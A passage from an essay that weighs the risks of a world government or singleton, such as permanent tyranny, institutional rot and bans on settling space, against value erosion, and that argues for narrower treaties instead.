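The most obvious danger is permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a global totalitarian state could be much more stable than past ones. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It could follow the rule "Avoid all change". Bostrom's paper ends with a similar warning that even if only a singleton could prevent catastrophe in the long run, whether anyone should try to build one now is a separate question.

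Hanson's objection to world government applies even to a well-meaning one. Organisms age, and he thinks software, legal systems and firms also tend to rot, as old parts become too entangled to change. This usually does limited harm, because new firms replace old ones and healthier states overtake decaying ones, but a world government would have no rivals to overtake it. He worries about cultural drift for the same reason, since a single world culture has no healthier neighbours to replace it.

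A world government could keep some of that variety by letting provinces and firms compete under its laws. This competition would help with bad products and bad local policies, but it wouldn't replace a constitution that had gone wrong. The government would also have to decide which kinds of competition to allow, and perhaps nobody could tell it if it chose badly. Hanson has also suggested that a world government might forbid settlement of other stars, because distant colonists could escape its control and later compete with it. Such a ban, though meant to protect the future, could leave most of the universe empty.

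New kinds of mind might suffer most from efforts to stop or steer selection. Carlsmith compares preventing competition to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Bostrom's proposal includes separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds. If those in charge misjudged which minds were conscious, they could impoverish or forbid beings whose lives were as good as ours. People have often seen outsiders as a threat to everything valuable, and in this case the outsiders might be unable to object because they don't exist yet.

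Suppose a world government would cut the chance of value erosion from 12% to 2%. It would be worth having on those grounds only if it added less than ten percentage points to the chance of something equally bad, such as a permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate either effect well, but ten points is a small margin for a government that had no rivals and that people could not escape.

This favours narrower measures. Assadi thinks coordination among many powers may be more promising than a world government. Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except locust-like ones, and Carlsmith agreed that this would help if few other values turned out to have a competitive advantage. A treaty that forbade a short list of practices would leave independent countries free to experiment and criticise one another. It would also be weaker, and some power might break it. Most broken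 treaties can be repaired, but a treaty on settling space might not be, because if one party launched its fastest probes, the others might never catch them.
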